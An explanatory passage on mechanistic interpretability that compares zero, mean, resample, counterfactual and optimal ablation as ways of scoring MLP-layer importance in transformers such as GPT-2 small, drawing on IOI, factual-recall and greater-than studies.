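# How zero, mean and resample ablation change estimates of MLP importance

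## What an MLP layer adds to a transformer and how its importance is measured

A transformer is the kind of neural network used in today's language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how likely that token is to come next. Each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between token positions, followed by a multilayer perceptron, or MLP layer, which transforms the information at each position separately.

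Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out which computations a trained network performs. Researchers often measure how much an MLP layer matters for a task, usually by ablation, which means replacing the layer's output with something else, running the model, and seeing how much worse the answer gets. The same layer can look negligible with one replacement and indispensable with another.

### The residual stream and the MLP layer

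A transformer holds one vector at each token position. In GPT-2 small, the 12-layer OpenAI model from 2019 used in much of this work, the vector has 768 numbers. It starts as an encoding of the token and its position, and each block adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself, and one layer can affect another only through it. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it.

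Write x for the stream as it enters a layer, and LN for layer normalisation, a step that rescales the vector before a block takes it in. The layer then makes two updates, which Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, sets out in nearly this form:

x′ = x + Attn(LN(x))

x″ = x′ + MLP(LN(x′))

The attention block also uses the streams at earlier positions, which the notation omits. The MLP layer's only input is x′, the stream at its own position after attention has added to it. The result, x″, passes to the next layer, and after the last layer a final matrix turns the stream into logits. In the Pythia suite, as Oskin notes, both blocks instead take the same x as input, so an MLP layer doesn't receive the output of the attention block in the same layer.

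Inside the MLP layer there are two matrices with a nonlinear function between them:

MLP(z) = V φ(U z)

In GPT-2 small, U maps the 768 numbers of z to 3,072 intermediate values, one per neuron, and V maps those back to 768. Neuron i corresponds to row uᵢ of U and column vᵢ of V. Its activation is aᵢ = φ(uᵢ · z), and the layer's output is the sum of aᵢvᵢ over all neurons. The row therefore determines which inputs activate the neuron, and the column determines what the neuron adds to the stream. The function φ is GELU, φ(s) = s Φ(s), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. It is close to s for large positive s and close to zero for large negative s.

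A single neuron therefore has something like an off state, but the layer as a whole does not. Its output is a sum of thousands of terms, and there is no reason to expect ordinary text ever to bring them all to zero at once. Even if it did, the output of the released GPT-2 would not be zero, because its MLP layers also add a fixed bias vector on every input. More importantly, the later layers were trained on a stream that always contained this layer's output. Suppose a component adds the value 100 to the stream on every prompt. That constant carries no information about the prompt, yet removing it could wreck the model's performance. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) credits this example, which concerns attention heads, to the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, and it applies equally to MLP layers. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits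 from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) adds that zeroing even an irrelevant component may push later, relevant ones off-distribution, into internal states unlike any that ordinary text produces. In Oskin's words, a transformer "has no null value for a component's output", so an ablation has to write something in its place.

### Three tasks

Researchers run these tests on narrow tasks, where they can generate many prompts from a template and know the right continuation. Three tasks recur in the literature on MLP ablation.

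In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, a model completes a sentence with a name. The prompt "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" should continue with "Mary", the name that the second clause has not repeated. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) built the task from 15 sentence templates. Across 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

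In a factual recall task, the model has to complete a prompt with a fact it learned in training, such as "Paris" after "The Eiffel Tower is in". In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used prompts like this on the larger GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) to find where in the network the fact comes from.

The greater-than task has many right answers. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, prompted GPT-2 small with sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which any two digits above 32 correctly complete. They scored the model by the total probability on the later years minus the total on the remaining ones. It averaged 81.7% out of a possible 100%.

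### An ablation, step by step

Take the IOI prompt above, and suppose the question is how much the MLP layer in layer 5 matters to the answer.

1. Run the intact model on the prompt and save its logits.
2. Choose a vector r to stand in for the layer's real output, which we may label m.
3. Run the same prompt again. Nothing changes until layer 5, where the stream becomes x′ + r in place of x′ + m. All later blocks then recompute their outputs from the altered stream.
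4. Compare the new logits with the saved ones, and average the difference over many prompts.

Ablating a component takes a few lines of code and does not change the model's weights. For example, *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a gate that multiplies a component's output by one or zero at every token position, just before the output is added to the residual stream.

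The ablation in effect adds the vector r − m to the stream, and step 3 recomputes everything downstream with that change. The score therefore includes both the layer's direct contribution to the logits and its indirect effect through later layers. (Path patching can separate the two by changing a component's output along selected routes only.) Recomputation can also hide an effect. When Wang and colleagues knocked out the three attention heads that do most to copy the right name into the answer, other heads took over much of the job, and the model's preference for the right name fell by only 5%. A component can therefore contribute a lot when it is present, even if ablating it causes only a small drop.

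Step 4 needs a measure. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, define the ablation loss gap of a component A in a model M as

Δ = P(M with A ablated) − P(M)

where P is the expected loss on the task. Loss is high when performance is bad, so a large Δ marks an important component. Li and Janson compute the loss against the intact model's own predictions. One can also compute it against the correct answers, and then Δ may come out negative, since an ablation sometimes removes a component that was pulling the model towards a mistake.

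Two measures of the change in output come up again and again. Logit difference is the logit of the right token minus the logit of a chosen wrong one, here "Mary" minus "John". It equals the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities. GPT-2 small averages 3.56 on IOI in the measurements of Wang and colleagues, which corresponds to a right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. At zero the two names are level, and below zero the model prefers "John". Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole distribution over next tokens. If p(t) is the probability of token t in the intact model and q(t) its probability after the ablation, then

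KL(p‖q) = Σ p(t) log [p(t) / q(t)]

with the sum running over the whole vocabulary. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical. With KL divergence as the loss, the intact model's loss against itself vanishes and Δ is simply the average divergence.

### Noising and denoising

The replacement r may come from a run on a second prompt, a technique that goes by the name of activation patching. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, pair the clean prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" with the corrupted prompt "The Colosseum is in", whose answer is "Rome". The experimenter can then move values in either direction. Noising runs the clean prompt but inserts a component's value from the corrupted run, to see whether "Paris" survives. Denoising runs the corrupted prompt but inserts the value from the clean run, to see whether "Paris" comes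 back. For denoising, Zhang and Nanda express the result as the share of the logit difference that the patch restores:

(LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

A value of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and 1 that it brought back the clean behaviour in full.

Noising and denoising the same component can give different results, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) show with a toy case in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Suppose a component C produces the right answer only if A and B both supply the right input. Noising either one breaks the answer, but denoising A alone doesn't restore it, because B is still corrupted. If C needs only one of them, noising A does no harm, because B still supplies the right input, and denoising A is enough to restore the answer. An MLP layer with a backup elsewhere in the model will therefore look useless under noising and important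 under denoising. Heimersheim and Nanda describe noising as a test of whether a component's value is necessary to maintain the behaviour, and denoising as a test of whether it is sufficient to restore it. Denoising a late component can restore the answer even though earlier components did most of the computation, because its clean value already reflects the clean values of everything upstream.

Overwriting with zeros or with an average belongs on the noising side, since the experimenter runs the clean prompt and watches for damage.

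### Why so much hangs on the score of an MLP layer

Attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention block, can be analyzed with linear algebra. Once we know how strongly a head attends to each earlier position, its output is a linear function of the stream, so an analyst can multiply its matrices with those of other heads to see what they do together. This doesn't work for an MLP layer, because the nonlinear function φ sits between U and V. Elhage and colleagues restricted their 2021 analysis to small models without MLP layers, partly because they had had "much less success in understanding MLP layers so far", and they called the omission a major weakness of the work. If d is the width of the stream, a standard layer has about 4d² weights in its attention block and 8d² in its MLP layer, so MLP layers hold about two thirds of the parameters in a standard transformer, leaving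 aside the token embeddings.

Progress since then has been partial. *Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM* (2025) still ranks the MLP among the least understood parts of the architecture. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) attributes the difficulty to superposition, in which a limited number of neurons encode a very large number of concepts, so few neurons represent a single concept. Recent methods work around this by approximating an MLP layer's output with a sparse combination of learned features and studying those features instead, as *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes.

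Researchers looking for a circuit, the subset of components that carries out a task, therefore have a reason to leave out the MLP layers, and they usually justify doing so with low ablation scores. In the best-known case, the IOI study, Wang and colleagues described a circuit made up entirely of attention heads and did not intervene on MLP layers in their main experiments. They reported that performance stayed good when they knocked out any single MLP layer other than the first, but that the model could not do the task when they knocked out all the MLP layers after the first. *TinySQL* (2025), a study of small models that turn questions into database queries, kept the attention heads intact and replaced MLP outputs with their averages over 200 examples. The first MLP layer mattered in every model. On the most complex data set both MLP layers mattered, so replacing their outputs with averages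 no longer preserved performance.

Other work finds that MLP layers are central. Hanna and colleagues attribute the greater-than computation mainly to late MLP layers, and Meng and colleagues trace factual recall to middle ones. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, automatically extracted circuits for six tasks in five newer models. In Llama-3.2-3B, MLP layers make up about 4% of the components but up to 41% of a circuit. Ablating another task's circuit lowered accuracy about as much as ablating the task's own, so the MLP layers' large share of a circuit does not show that they are specific to that task.

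An MLP layer's importance score needs a closer look before a researcher dismisses the layer or builds an explanation around it. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) list six decisions that define an ablation, including the direction of patching and the token positions affected. They found that no two of seven earlier studies had made all six decisions the same way. Three choices deserve particular attention for MLP layers.

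One choice is the replacement value, which can be zero, an average, the output from another prompt, or a constant found by training. This choice does not always change the conclusion. In *Beyond Importance* (2026), the first MLP layer of GPT-2 small ranks as the most important component group for factual recall whether the replacement is zero, a mean or a swapped value, though the size of the effect varies.

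The choice of source prompts, which supply the averages or swapped values, also matters. An average over other sentences about two people and a gift, unlike one over unrelated text, preserves what those sentences have in common, such as the fact that a name should come next.

The remaining choice is how much to replace at once, from a single neuron to every MLP layer. In the IOI study, this choice alone determined whether the model could still do the task.

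## Choosing the replacement value: zero, mean, resample or optimal constant

*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) notes that researchers often leave their choice of the replacement vector r implicit. This choice can change which of two layers ranks higher.

### The definitions

Let h(x) be the layer's output on prompt x at one token position. Let X′ be another prompt, drawn at random from the reference distribution (the set of prompts that supplies means and resampled values), and let E be the average over that set.

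| Ablation | Vector written on prompt x | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | What the model loses if the layer adds nothing |
| Mean | E[h(X′)] | How much it matters that the output departs from its average |
| Resample | h(X′) | How much it matters that the output comes from x and not from some other prompt |
| Counterfactual | h(π(x)), where π(x) is a minimally edited copy of x | How much the edited detail matters |
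| Optimal | a*, the constant with the lowest expected loss | How well the model could still do if the output carried no information about x |

Zero ablation is the easiest to run because it needs no other prompts. Mean ablation takes more care when prompts differ in length, as IOI prompts do. Li and Janson averaged over 20,000 IOI prompts, separately for each token position. Only the longest prompts reach the last positions, and an average over so few would have revealed which prompt it came from, so they pooled the late positions into a single average. Differences in length also complicate resampling, so they padded the second prompt on the left when it was shorter.

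Li and Janson call an ablation total if the replacement is statistically independent of the input x, and partial otherwise. Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation are total. Counterfactual ablation is partial because π(x) shares most of its tokens with x, so the layer's output on π(x) still carries information about x.

### A layer with a linear effect

Suppose the score Y, say the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", depends linearly on the layer's output. Then

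Y(x) = b(x) + c(x), with c(x) = u · h(x)

where u is a fixed vector and b(x) collects everything that does not pass through the layer. Let the contribution c have mean m and standard deviation s across prompts. Writing r in place of h(x) changes the score by

d = u · r − c(x)

Under zero ablation, d is −c(x). Its mean is −m and its mean square is m² + s², because the mean square of any quantity is its squared mean plus its variance. Under mean ablation, d is m − c(x), which has mean zero and mean square s². Under resample ablation, d is c(X′) − c(x), the difference between two independent draws from the same distribution. Its mean is also zero, but the variances of the two draws add, so its mean square is 2s².

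One formula covers every total ablation. If u · r has mean k and variance v, then

E[d²] = (k − m)² + v + s²

The term s² is present whatever replacement value the experimenter chooses. Mean ablation adds nothing to it. Zero ablation adds m², because it sets k to 0 when the layer's mean contribution is m. Resampling adds another s², because the replacement also varies from draw to draw.

For example, layer A might contribute about 3 on every prompt (m = 3, s = 0.5), while layer B's contribution averages zero but varies much more between prompts (m = 0, s = 2).

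| | Zero | Mean | Resample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer A, average squared change | 9.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Layer B, average squared change | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Layer A, average signed change | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| Layer B, average signed change | 0 | 0 | 0 |

By squared change, zero ablation ranks A well ahead of B, while mean and resample ablation both put B ahead by a factor of 16. All three importance estimates are correct. Deleting A lowers the score by about 3 on every prompt, but A's contribution barely varies between prompts.

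*Beyond Importance* extends this algebra from a single number to the vectors written by a real layer. The expected squared change is 2C when the replacement comes from another prompt and C + N when it is zero, plus error terms for nonlinearity and other departures from the assumptions. C is the variance of the layer's contribution, measured by its effect on the output, and N is the contribution's squared mean. Resampling therefore changes the output more than zeroing does when C exceeds N, as in layer B. Simulations with 10,000 pairs of prompts per setting matched the predictions to within sampling noise, but C was larger than N in all of them, so none tested a component like layer A.

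The same split appears with only two prompts. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves, for a simplified one-block model, that patching a component shifts the decision in proportion to the difference between its values on the two prompts, while ablating it shifts the decision in proportion to its value on the current prompt. Neither effect bounds the other. If a layer contributes 3 on both prompts, patching it has no effect but zeroing it causes a drop of 3. If it contributes 0 on the first prompt and 4 on the second, zeroing it on the first prompt has no effect, but patching in its value from the second causes a change of 4.

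How much the m² term matters in practice depends on the model. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) located the 1% of units most involved in a grammatical contrast, ablated them with zeros and with means, and compared the losses in accuracy. In Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, the two sets of losses correlated at 0.988 to 0.999. Average activations in these models are around 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵, so zero and the mean are almost the same replacement. The correlation was 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2, whose average activations often differ significantly from zero. The units came from all layers, so these figures are only indirect evidence about MLP outputs. Still, much of the published evidence on MLP ablation comes from GPT-2 small, which belongs to the family where the choice between zero and mean made the most difference.

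A component can also look like layer A when no one has checked what its constant part does. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* describes a three-layer model that continues number sequences. Replacing the outputs of the middle layer's attention heads with averages over 1,000 samples raised the error from 0.0001 to 0.0002. The paper concludes that the heads' outputs hardly depend on their inputs and act as a bias term, though the error doubled, so this may understate the dependence. Mean ablation leaves a bias in place, so this test can't show whether the model needs that bias.

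### Signed changes can cancel

Many studies report the average change in the score rather than the average squared change. For layer B, the average change is zero under all three ablations, so the layer appears to have no effect.

Suppose the right name is "Mary" on half the prompts and "John" on the other half, and layer B always adds 2 in favour of the right name. If the score is "Mary" minus "John", zeroing the layer lowers the score by 2 on the "Mary" prompts and raises it by 2 on the "John" prompts. The average change is zero, although the ablation has made the model worse on every prompt.

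Scoring the right name minus the wrong one fixes this case. Zero and mean ablation now lower the score by 2 every time. Resampling leaves the score unchanged when the second prompt calls for the same name and lowers it by 4 when it calls for the other, averaging 2. Under either way of scoring, the average squared change is 4 for zero ablation, 4 for mean ablation and 8 for resampling. Studies can find a nonzero average drop under mean ablation, which the linear case with a fixed u rules out, because the direction that counts as right changes from prompt to prompt along with the layer's output.

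Measuring the change relative to the right answer helps only if the layer pushes consistently in one direction. A layer that raises the right answer by 2 on half the prompts and lowers it by 2 on the other half would still have a signed average of zero. KL divergence avoids this problem because it is never negative, so effects on different prompts can't cancel out.

### Where real models depart from the linear case

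Layer normalisation divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a large constant can shrink the stream, and normalisation then scales up whatever is left. If the stream's size halves, the other components' contributions double. GPT-2 applies a final normalisation before it computes the logits, so even the last MLP layer's effect on the logits is not exactly linear, although no later block processes its output.

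Later MLP layers and attention blocks can cause further departures from the linear formula. Suppose a layer contributes +2 on half the prompts and −2 on the rest, but a later layer responds only to the contribution's size, not its sign. Resampling then changes nothing, since every draw has size 2. The mean contribution is 0, a value the layer never produces, and substituting it removes an effect of 2 on every prompt. The squared change is 4 under zero or mean ablation and 0 under resample ablation. The linear formula would have given 4 for zero or mean ablation and 8 for resample ablation.

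Trained models also depart from the linear case. In *Beyond Importance*, MLP 0 of GPT-2 small scores 0.103 on factual recall under mean ablation but only about 0.078 under zero ablation. A fixed linear effect could not produce this ordering, because zero ablation would score m² + s² and mean ablation would score s².

The choice of replacement value sometimes makes little difference. When Oskin removed the components that an analysis tool had identified as necessary for a prediction, the results under zero, mean and resample ablation were within seven points of one another. If a prediction depends heavily on a few components, replacing them with almost any value will disrupt it.

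### Deleting information and inserting misleading information

Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can harm the model. Deletion removes information about x that later layers would have used. Spoofing inserts information that is wrong for x. The later layers may then respond as they would to some other prompt x′, or the inserted information may contradict what the remaining components have written to the residual stream, putting the model in internal states that never occurred in training.

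They illustrate the difference with a classifier that has two possible inputs and relies on a single component to tell them apart. It outputs the probabilities (1, 0) for the first input and (0, 1) for the second. If the component's information simply disappeared, a sensible output would be (0.5, 0.5), and the KL divergence from the intact prediction would be log 2, or about 0.69. If the experimenter instead replaces the component's value with its value on the other input, the model puts all its probability on the wrong label and the divergence is infinite. The component's role is the same in both cases, so the difference in divergence comes entirely from the replacement value.

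"Optimal Ablation for Interpretability" argues that an importance score should measure deletion alone. The replacement in a total ablation is independent of x, so every total ablation deletes everything the component conveyed about x. If one total ablation hurts more than another, the extra harm must come from spoofing. In the linear case, the deletion part is s², and spoofing adds m² under zero ablation and s² under resampling.

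### The optimal constant

If spoofing accounts for the differences between total ablations, the best estimate of deletion comes from the replacement that does the least harm. Optimal ablation writes in the constant

a* = argminₐ E[L(M(X; a), M(X))]

where M(X) is the intact model's prediction on prompt X, M(X; a) is its prediction with a in place of the component's output, and L is the loss between the two.

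Li and Janson prove that no total ablation has a smaller loss gap than replacing the MLP's output with the constant that minimizes expected loss. A total ablation replaces the output with a value, constant or random, that is independent of the prompt.

1. Fix a value a that R might take. Because R is independent of the prompt, the prompts that happen to receive a are a fair sample of all prompts, and their expected loss is g(a).
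2. The expected loss under R is therefore the average of g over the values that R takes, E[g(R)].
3. By definition g(a*) is the smallest value of g, and an average can't be lower than the smallest value. So g(a*) ≤ E[g(R)].
4. Subtracting the intact model's loss from both sides gives Δ for optimal ablation ≤ Δ for R.

The replacement value R is constant in zero and mean ablation but varies in resample ablation. The argument fails at step 1 for counterfactual ablation, because h(π(x)) depends on x.

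With squared error and a linear effect, a* is the mean. Li and Janson show that this holds even if the linear map varies from prompt to prompt, provided that the map is independent of the component's output. Otherwise a* can be far from the mean. For the layer that contributes +2 or −2 to a later layer that responds only to size, either value is an optimal constant with no loss, whereas substituting the mean removes the whole effect.

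There is no formula for a* in a real network, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent, keeping the model's weights fixed. A trained constant gives an upper bound on the optimal gap, because training may stop short of the true minimum.

### The comparison on IOI

Li and Janson tested how much the replacement value matters by ablating each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers on IOI, one at a time, in six ways. Their counterfactual prompts replace the names with other random names, and "counterfactual mean" is the component's average output over these prompts. Each gap is the KL divergence between the outputs of the intact and ablated models.

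| | Zero | Mean | Resample | Counterfactual mean | Optimal | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap | 0.0584 | 0.0405 | 0.0559 | 0.0412 | 0.0035 | 0.0296 |
| Optimal gap as a share of this gap, median component | 11.1% | 33.0% | 17.7% | 31.7% | 100% | 88.9% |
| Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation | 0.590 | 0.825 | 0.828 | 0.833 | 0.907 | 1 |

For the median component, a well-chosen constant avoids about 89% of the damage caused by zero ablation, 67% of that caused by mean ablation and 82% of that caused by resampling. Li and Janson conclude that spoofing accounts for most of the scores from these three older methods.

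For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change in the logits, so in the linear case resampling should open about twice the gap that the mean does. The median shares of 33.0% for resampling and 17.7% for the mean fit that fairly well, though a ratio of two medians is only a rough guide. The linear case also implies that the mean is close to the best constant, but this is badly wrong on IOI, where the best constant does at most a third of the mean's damage for half of the components.

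For the median component, the optimal gap is 88.9% of the counterfactual gap, but the average optimal gap is less than an eighth of the average counterfactual gap. A few components with very large counterfactual gaps must account for most of the counterfactual average. These are likely to be the components that an analyst of the task cares about, and the two methods give them very different gaps even where they rank them the same.

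Li and Janson compare other methods against counterfactual ablation because it changes only a few tokens and so, they argue, causes less spoofing than the other older methods. They also argue that optimal ablation may give better estimates than counterfactual ablation. The correlation of 0.907 between the two shows that they produce similar rankings on IOI, but not which is right when they differ.

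A more important problem for MLP layers is that the comparison pools them with the heads. Heads make up 144 of the 156 components, or 92%, so the medians and correlations mostly describe heads. The twelve MLP layers could behave quite differently without moving the median much. The constant is also less constrained for MLP layers. Li and Janson train a head's constant in the head's own 64-dimensional output space, so it can't write anything to the stream that the head could never write. An MLP layer's constant at each position can be any vector of 768 numbers, including many that the layer never produces.

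### Which baseline is right

Part of the disagreement is about what the experimenter wants to explain. Miller and colleagues hold that the choice of ablation helps define the task. If an account of IOI should include how the model determines that a name comes next, zero ablation is the natural choice, because the intact components must then produce the whole behaviour on their own. If the sentence frame is taken as given and only the choice between the two names needs explaining, a mean over IOI prompts is more suitable, because it preserves the frame and a mean over unrelated text would not. What mean ablation measures therefore depends on the reference distribution the experimenter chooses.

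Some researchers choose zero because it is severe. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output into its average and the deviation from it, and notes that zero ablation removes both parts while mean ablation removes only the deviation. The study uses zero ablation as an aggressive test, and takes a large drop only as evidence that the model needs the heads "under complete removal". That reading is fair, and would be equally fair for layer A above. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the mean slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning for a component. Models trained with components randomly dropped out are an exception, because their later layers have learned to handle zeros. Li and Janson note that this kind of training also spreads each computation over many components, so that none of them looks very important.

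*Causal scrubbing*, which introduces a method for testing explanations by resampling the activations that an explanation treats as unimportant, argues for resampling over both zero and mean, partly because a zero or a mean may be a value the component never produces, as in the example of +2 and −2, whereas an output from another prompt is a real output. Li and Janson have a good answer to this. A network's components all respond to the same prompt, so their values are almost deterministically related, and an output from another prompt is realistic on its own but not in combination with the rest of the stream. On this view, nearly any intervention takes the model off-distribution, and it is more useful to ask whether the later layers process the result differently from a normal input.

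*Causal scrubbing* also argues that ablation can change performance by accident. For example, a model that predicts a number might give larger answers when one component is set to its mean. Mean ablation would then increase the error on data where the model already guesses too high, making the component look important, but make the model look better on data where it guesses too low. Li and Janson avoid this false improvement by comparing the ablated model's predictions with the intact model's, but their method would still count the shift as damage.

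The argument most relevant to MLP layers is that ablating a module can activate a backup, which hides the module's importance. *Causal scrubbing* describes a hypothetical model with three modules that has learned, through dropout in training, to use module 3 whenever module 2 outputs zero. Zero ablation of module 2 then barely reduces performance, as does mean ablation if the mean is zero, so module 2 seems unimportant even though the model normally depends on it. Resampling replaces module 2's output with a nonzero output from a different input, so the model doesn't switch to module 3 and performance drops.

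*Causal scrubbing* counts this drop as evidence that module 2 matters. For Li and Janson, most of it would be spoofing, because the model can do nearly as well without module 2's information. They could accept the same measurements and still disagree about what they mean. The drop under resampling refutes the claim that the model's normal computation makes no use of the component's output, which zeroing fails to refute. But the drop is irrelevant to whether the model could perform the task without that information.

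Some also argue that mean ablation is worth running only as an approximation to resampling that takes less compute. On this view, the goal is to measure the model's average output over many possible replacements, E[f(R)], but mean ablation gives f(E[R]). These are equal if f is linear and can differ a lot if it is not. One reply is that resampling takes no more compute than mean ablation, since both need only a single run with altered values. But a single draw pushes the model toward one particular wrong answer, the answer to the prompt it came from, while the mean doesn't favor any particular answer.

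The linear case shows what is at stake in this exchange. If the experimenter averages the model's scores over K independent draws before comparing them with the intact score, the expected squared change is

s² + s²/K

In a linear model, averaging the model's outputs over K draws before measuring the damage gives an expected damage of s² + s²/K, where s² is the damage from mean ablation. One draw gives 2s², the usual resampling result, and many draws give close to s². The extra s²/K arises because each draw pushes the model toward a particular wrong answer, an effect that averaging over many draws removes. If a study instead measures the damage from each draw and then averages, the expected damage stays at 2s² however many draws it uses. A study that reports resample ablation should therefore say whether it averaged before or after measuring the damage. In a nonlinear model, averaging over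 many draws can still give a different result from mean ablation, and only resampling uses outputs that the layer actually produces.

Heimersheim and Nanda prefer corrupted prompts to all of these because they let the experimenter choose which information to change. The residual stream on "The Colosseum is in" reflects that the text is English, that it concerns a landmark and that a location should follow. Ablation affects components that handle any of this information. Patching from "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark but keeps the language and sentence structure the same. This is more precise, but the conclusion applies only to the difference between the two prompts.

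There is little outside evidence about which value works best. One test uses the backup heads in GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, which take over when other heads are ablated. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked heads by the effect of ablating each one alone, then scored how well the ranking identified the backups, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The ranking scored 0.603 with zeros, 0.691 with resampled values and 0.753 with means. A ranking that accounted for each head's effect when other heads were also ablated scored between 0.941 and 0.974, whatever the replacement. For finding backups, at least, accounting for other ablations mattered more than the choice of replacement value.

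### What a trained constant can hide

Optimal ablation gives the lowest score of any total ablation and does not depend on a subjective choice of baseline, but it does not fully settle the dispute. Li and Janson use it to measure the best performance the model could have achieved without the component. A low optimal gap shows that a constant can replace the component on these prompts with little loss in performance, though the component may still have been doing something useful.

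In layer A, for example, the optimal constant contributes 3 and the squared change is only 0.25, although the score drops by about 3 if the layer adds nothing. The change is small because the trained constant supplies what the layer normally would. Mean ablation has the same problem, but training makes it worse because gradient descent can also search for values that compensate for other losses.

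An optimal constant can reproduce many of the model's answers simply because the prompts are unbalanced. If the answer is "Paris" on 90 of 100 prompts, a model ablated with a constant that promotes "Paris" will usually give the same answer as the intact model, even if the layer normally works out the city from the landmark. The experimenter should at least balance the answers and test the constant on prompts that were not used to train it.

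Backups are harder to guard against. In the example with three modules, gradient descent would tend to find the value of module 2 that activates module 3, because that value gives the lowest loss. Li and Janson acknowledge that optimal ablation may elicit mechanisms that the model did not already use for the task. They think it unlikely that a model has many of these for a complex task, since the redundancy would waste capacity. This is reasonable but not safe to assume, because GPT-2 small has backup heads for IOI, and *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* cites a result by Makelov and colleagues that patching part of an activation can change behaviour by activating a dormant pathway.

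The optimal gap can also overstate a component's importance. If a component always encodes something definite, such as which of two names came first, there may be no constant that is neutral for the later layers. In that case, any constant encodes specific information about the prompt, whether or not it is true, and the score still includes some effect of spoofing.

A large optimal gap is strong evidence that the model uses prompt-specific information in a layer's output, provided that training brought the constant close to the minimum loss, because no fixed vector can replace that information. A small gap is weaker evidence that the layer is unimportant, since the layer may supply a constant that the model needs or do work that a backup component can take over. Zero ablation of the same layer helps reveal a needed constant, and resampling helps reveal a backup that stays inactive as long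 as the layer's output looks normal.

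## The same MLP layers scored under different replacement values

If an MLP layer's effect on the score were linear and the same on every prompt, zero ablation would never give the layer a lower score than mean ablation, and resample ablation, which swaps in the output from another prompt, would give twice the mean-ablation score. Few experiments test this by changing only the replacement value for the same MLP layer. *Beyond Importance* (Guo, Du and Chen) provides the fullest comparison, covering the 24 blocks of GPT-2 small (12 attention blocks and 12 MLP layers) and the 56 blocks of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a newer and larger model.

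### Three replacements for MLP 0

The main experiment uses 500 factual recall prompts, each paired with a donor prompt on which the model's answer has a similar margin. The experimenters overwrite one block's output at the final token only, either with the donor's output or with zeros, and let the rest of the model recompute. After "Yahoo! Tech is owned by", for example, GPT-2 small's top prediction is "Yahoo". Replacing MLP 0's output with its output from "Cologne Carnival can be found in" drops "Yahoo" to 95th place.

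Let Y be this margin, the logit difference in the intact model, and Y′ the margin after the replacement. The score is

E[(Y − Y′)²] / (2 Var(Y))

A replacement that turned the margin into an independent random draw from its usual distribution would score 1. In an appendix, Guo, Du and Chen repeat the swaps and add mean ablation on the same pairs. They report the zero-ablation scores as differences from the swap scores, 0.092 for MLP 0 and 0.029 for attention block 9 (counting from 0). These differences give the last column here.

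| | Swap | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP 0 | 0.170 | 0.103 | 0.078 |
| Attention block 9 | 0.038 | 0.027 | 0.009 |

In the main run, MLP 0 had a swap score of 0.181. The difference between its swap and zero scores was 0.103, so its zero score was again 0.078. Undoing the normalisation and taking square roots gives a typical change in the margin of 0.58 standard deviations under swapping, 0.45 under mean ablation and 0.39 under zero ablation.

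Zeroing did the least damage of the three. The swap score exceeds the mean score by 0.067 and the zero score by 0.092, so mean ablation did more damage than zeroing. *Beyond Importance* describes mean ablation as the gentler way to delete a component and on that basis predicts a smaller gap between swap and mean than between swap and zero, but a gentler ablation would have a lower score and therefore a larger gap.

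This ordering is uncertain for MLP 0 because the 95% interval for its mean-ablation score (0.078 to 0.132) just touches its zero-ablation score. The evidence is stronger for attention block 9, whose interval (0.022 to 0.033) is well above its zero-ablation score of 0.009.

Replacing a layer's output with its mean can do more harm than replacing it with zero, because the mean includes what the layer writes on other prompts. Suppose half the prompts ask for a place and half for a company, and the layer's output has no effect on the margin for its own kind of prompt but would lower it by 4 on the other kind. Zeroing the layer then changes nothing. The mean contains half of the other kind's output, so it lowers the margin by 2 on every prompt, a squared change of 4. A random swap lowers the margin by 4 half the time, for an average squared change of 8. This matches the order in the table even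 though the effect on each prompt is linear, because the same output affects different prompts differently. Nonlinear processing in later layers could also produce this order, and MLP 0 has eleven layers after it.

The main consequence for experimenters is that, unlike in the linear case, they can't use the difference between the zero and mean scores to estimate the layer's squared constant part. Here the difference is negative (−0.025).

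### Ninth place or first

In the main result of *Beyond Importance*, MLP 0 ranks first of the 24 blocks in GPT-2 small on factual recall under swapping, but 9th by the zero-ablation baseline, 11th by direct logit attribution and 13th by a gradient method called AtP*. Each of the three lower ranks seems to have a different cause.

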